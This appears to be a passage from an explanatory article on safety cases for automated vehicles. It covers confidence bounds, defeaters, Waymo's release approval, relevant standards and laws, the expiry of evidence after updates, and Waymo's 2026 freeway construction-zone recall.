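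The lower bound deserves less trust than the ranking of doubts because it depends on the constant 2 in the formulas and on the value of t, which is a matter of judgement. Herd and Burton acknowledge that experiments still have to show how well such intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the same logic to connect test metrics with safety requirements, but a requirement of 98% also needs justification.

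In Herd and Burton's example, a network has to recognise construction-site signs so that a car can return control to its driver. It recognised 470 of 480, or 98%. The lower bound on its recognition rate was 95.6% based on sample size alone, and 94% after a discount for imperfect confidence scores. The bound was 91% if the data covered 99% of the listed combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and 70% if it covered 90%.

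### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. For example, "The network misses people in dark coats in fog" would rebut the claim that the network finds pedestrians reliably. "Nobody checked the supplier's data" would undercut the support for that claim, although the claim could still be true.

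*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method in which engineers search for defeaters throughout development. They must show that each one is mistaken, or change the system or the argument until it no longer applies. They can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is unsafe, and see how much of it they can support.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method and states that a claim counts as unsupported until its defeaters are resolved, as does every claim above it. In the example with 40,000 tests, the supplier's unchecked figure would leave the whole case without support. Subjective logic would instead give 98.76% with a wide interval.

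Stopping the approval is the better response when someone can settle the doubt in a week. It works less well for doubts that nobody can fully settle, such as whether the network has an unknown weakness. Developers would be wrong to declare that doubt resolved, but they could never release anything if they treated it as an open defeater. They need to limit the possible damage, for instance with a guard or a small first fleet, and state in the safety case that the doubt remains.

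Some engineers count defeaters to measure confidence. As Herd and Burton explain, a claim with five defeaters, three of them eliminated, gets a score of 3/5. This does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true. Engineers can also inflate the score to 8/10 by adding five trivial defeaters and eliminating them all, without learning anything about the car. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a written record of each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and, if the engineers dismissed it, their reasons. A later reviewer can then reopen the question when an assumption changes.

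### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. It writes its case as tables of ordinary prose, in which each argument has a link to its evidence, a statement of its limits and a counterargument. The counterargument must include an alternative and Waymo's reasons for rejecting it.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria by which Waymo judges each release. Several concern driving, such as predicted crash rates, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car stops where it should not. Others concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known problems. The safety case has to show that each criterion is reasonable and give credible evidence that the release meets it.

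One test compares the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching a traffic conflict develop. This is a harder standard than the average driver in crash statistics, but the test covers only simulated conflicts that another road user starts. Its results also depend on how well the model represents attentive drivers.

Each criterion has an owner who reports on the release. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides. The board can also limit the release to certain conditions, introduce it gradually, or cap the miles the fleet may drive in each city. Favarò and colleagues give the example that the company can hold back operation in denser fog.

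No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues consider it currently impossible to calculate a fully quantitative total of the risks from all sources. Zoox (2026), by contrast, reports that it checks whether the "combined, quantified risk" from driving behaviour, the vehicle itself and its operations meets its targets. A single total is easier to compare with a target, but readers may not see how much of it depends on judgement. Herd and colleagues observe that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually unavailable, and that safety cases in industry combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

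Waymo's approach has the opposite weakness. An outsider cannot tell how a poor result on one criterion would weigh against good results on the others. Favarò and colleagues also do not publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. In the meantime, readers can examine the structure of Waymo's argument but cannot check whether a particular release satisfied it.

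### The objection from confirmation bias

Critics such as the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a tidy diagram of claims can make weak evidence look convincing.

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined their work.

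The usual reply is that engineers should argue against each claim as well as for it. *Assurance 2.0* notes that good external reviewers protect against the bias but usually join near the end, so it builds counterarguments into every step. At Waymo, the safety experts who write the case are independent of the teams whose methods it describes, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

*Differential Bias* (2022) cites 2012 work by Huang and colleagues that found that people who read selectively made better decisions after they saw counterarguments. But those people were not reviewing a safety case, and they were given the counterarguments. Safety engineers have to think of their own, probably with the same blind spots that shaped the case.

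Lists of past defeaters may help with that. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) compiles one from published safety cases, but leaves tests with users to future work. A convincing experiment would give two groups of engineers the same safety case with known flaws planted in it, ask only one group to search for defeaters, and compare how many flaws each group found. In this field, nobody has yet measured the benefit of arguing against each claim, but it is a sensible precaution because the effort is small compared with the harm of a crash. Reviewers from outside the company are still needed, because they have less reason to want the system judged safe.

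### What standards and laws require

Several standards and laws now cover such arguments. For cars, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any component breaking, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on machine learning. A planned UN regulation would cover automated driving in many countries, and the EU's AI Act covers many kinds of "high-risk" AI systems.

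| Rule | Status | On uncertainty | On explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Find triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including from unknown scenarios | No duty to explain a network |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a preliminary specification | Argue that errors due to the data or model are acceptably rare, and keep checking in use | One of several properties that can support the argument |
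| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Address unknowns in the safety case and track safety indicators in use | The argument must be clear to an independent assessor |
| EASA guidance | Concept paper of 2024, formal proposal in November 2025 | Define and monitor the operating conditions, and indicate confidence in outputs | Separate objectives for users and for developers and investigators |
| UN regulation | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 | Safety case, tests and reports from operation | The manufacturer explains its safety approach to the authorities |
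| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties postponed | State the system's accuracy and the circumstances that reduce it | Users must be able to interpret the output |

An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most of these duties will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they update the detailed rules under those laws.

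The rules differ most on explanation, where EASA's guidance goes furthest. The automotive standards mainly require developers to explain their safety argument, which they can do without knowing how the network recognises a pedestrian. This is probably reasonable, because current explanations of network decisions are unreliable in new conditions. A duty to explain every decision might produce plausible explanations that do not reflect how the network made its decisions.

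None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for a perception network or a minimum level of confidence that the network meets it. The "4+1" principles require confidence to match the risk but do not specify how much confidence a given risk requires. An authority reviewing a safety case therefore has to judge its targets as well as its evidence.

### When evidence expires

A safety case describes one version of a machine in one set of conditions. The following table applies this to the main claims about an automated car.

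| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network finds pedestrians in the stated conditions | Tests in each condition, with checked labels | Too many misses in any one condition | After retraining, a sensor change or a move to a new area |
| The monitor warns in time | Tests in conditions not used to set its threshold, with measured delays | A hazard for which the warning came too late | When the monitor, the network it watches or the conditions change |
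| The guard stops the car before an obstacle | A proof, plus measurements of sensor error and braking | A sensor error or braking distance outside the proof's assumptions | When brakes, tyres, sensors or top speed change |
| Engineers know why the car brakes | Scene edits with controls, and correct predictions in new scenes | A wrong prediction | After retraining |
| The simulator predicts real failures | The same tests in simulation and reality | Real failures in tests that succeeded in simulation | When the simulator, sensors or operating domain change |
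| The fleet crashes less than human drivers | Mileage, crash reports and a fair human benchmark | A fair comparison showing as many crashes or more | Gradually, with each release, and at once for new kinds of road |
| A repair removed a fault | Replays of the recorded events, new variants and later driving | A recurrence from the same cause | When any component that interacts with the repair changes |

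Someone has to notice when evidence in a safety case no longer applies. Zoox updates its safety case before every software release, hardware change or revision of its operations that could affect safety. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the contracts between components and updating them whenever the model, its training data or its operating domain changes. For example, if a perception contract assumes light fog and a new network has different training data, the old test results should not carry over without a justification.

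Collecting all the evidence again for every update would be impractical. Waymo combines tests of the new release with road data from earlier releases that it still considers relevant, and the weight of the old data depends partly on how much has changed. This is a less formal version of the statistical methods for carrying evidence over after a change. Judging how much has changed is the hard part, because retraining can alter a network's behaviour everywhere at once, and engineers who cannot interpret the weights have to run tests to find where it got worse.

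Engineers can test an update on real roads in shadow mode, in which the new network processes the car's sensor data but does not control the car. They can then compare its object lists with the old network's and with recordings of what was there. Shadow mode is useful for testing perception but weaker for testing planning, because other road users respond to what the old software does.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes continuing to calculate confidence in a safety argument while the machine is in use. It starts with test results for a traffic-cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. It then revises the confidence with evidence from operation. This is difficult because identifying a missed cone usually takes another sensor or a person.

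A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update but is a poor way to find rare faults. Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. Suppose a new release has a fault that leads to one citation per 1.5 million miles, as the school bus fault did. If a tenth of the fleet uses the release for a week, the chance of at least one citation is 23%. If the whole fleet uses it, the chance is 93%, but the expected number of citations is ten times as high.

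### Taking the cars off the freeway

When the evidence no longer supports a safety claim, a developer can narrow the operating domain until the claim is no longer needed. Waymo did this twice in the spring of 2026. It had started offering freeway rides the previous November, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The next day, the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures and response to them. The cars then returned to the freeway. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following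 day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report does not identify which cause applied to each car. A wrong priority resembles the school bus fault and would require a different rule, while a failure of recognition would require better perception.

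The first repair seems to have addressed only part of the problem. Better information about planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it helps less when the car is already on the freeway and the cones begin beside it. A defeater such as "cars may enter a closure from the next lane" would have been easy to write down in April, but it is not publicly known whether anyone at Waymo did so.

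Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, covering 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, described the remedy as still under development and the freeway restriction as the interim measure. Waymo had begun installing new software on 16 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, so the car now responds while it is still uncertain. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote workers can help more. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

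Driverless freeway experience can hardly have justified that decision. The 13 known entries in April and May fell on three days within a 38-day period. If clusters of entries continued at that rate and the repair had no effect, there would still be a 49% chance of nine days without an entry. It would take about 38 days of freeway driving to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Waymo must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation, supervised driving and its analysis of the causes. That can be legitimate, but the safety case should then treat the return to the freeway as provisional and state what would end it.

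The freeway restriction worked well. It took effect within a day, before anyone understood the fault, and nobody was hurt in the construction zones. It was also easy to enforce, because a map shows where the freeways are. Restrictions based on weather are harder to enforce, because they work only if the car, or someone monitoring it, recognises floodwater or dense fog in time. Waymo recalled its software in May because the software had failed to stop cars from driving into flooded roads.
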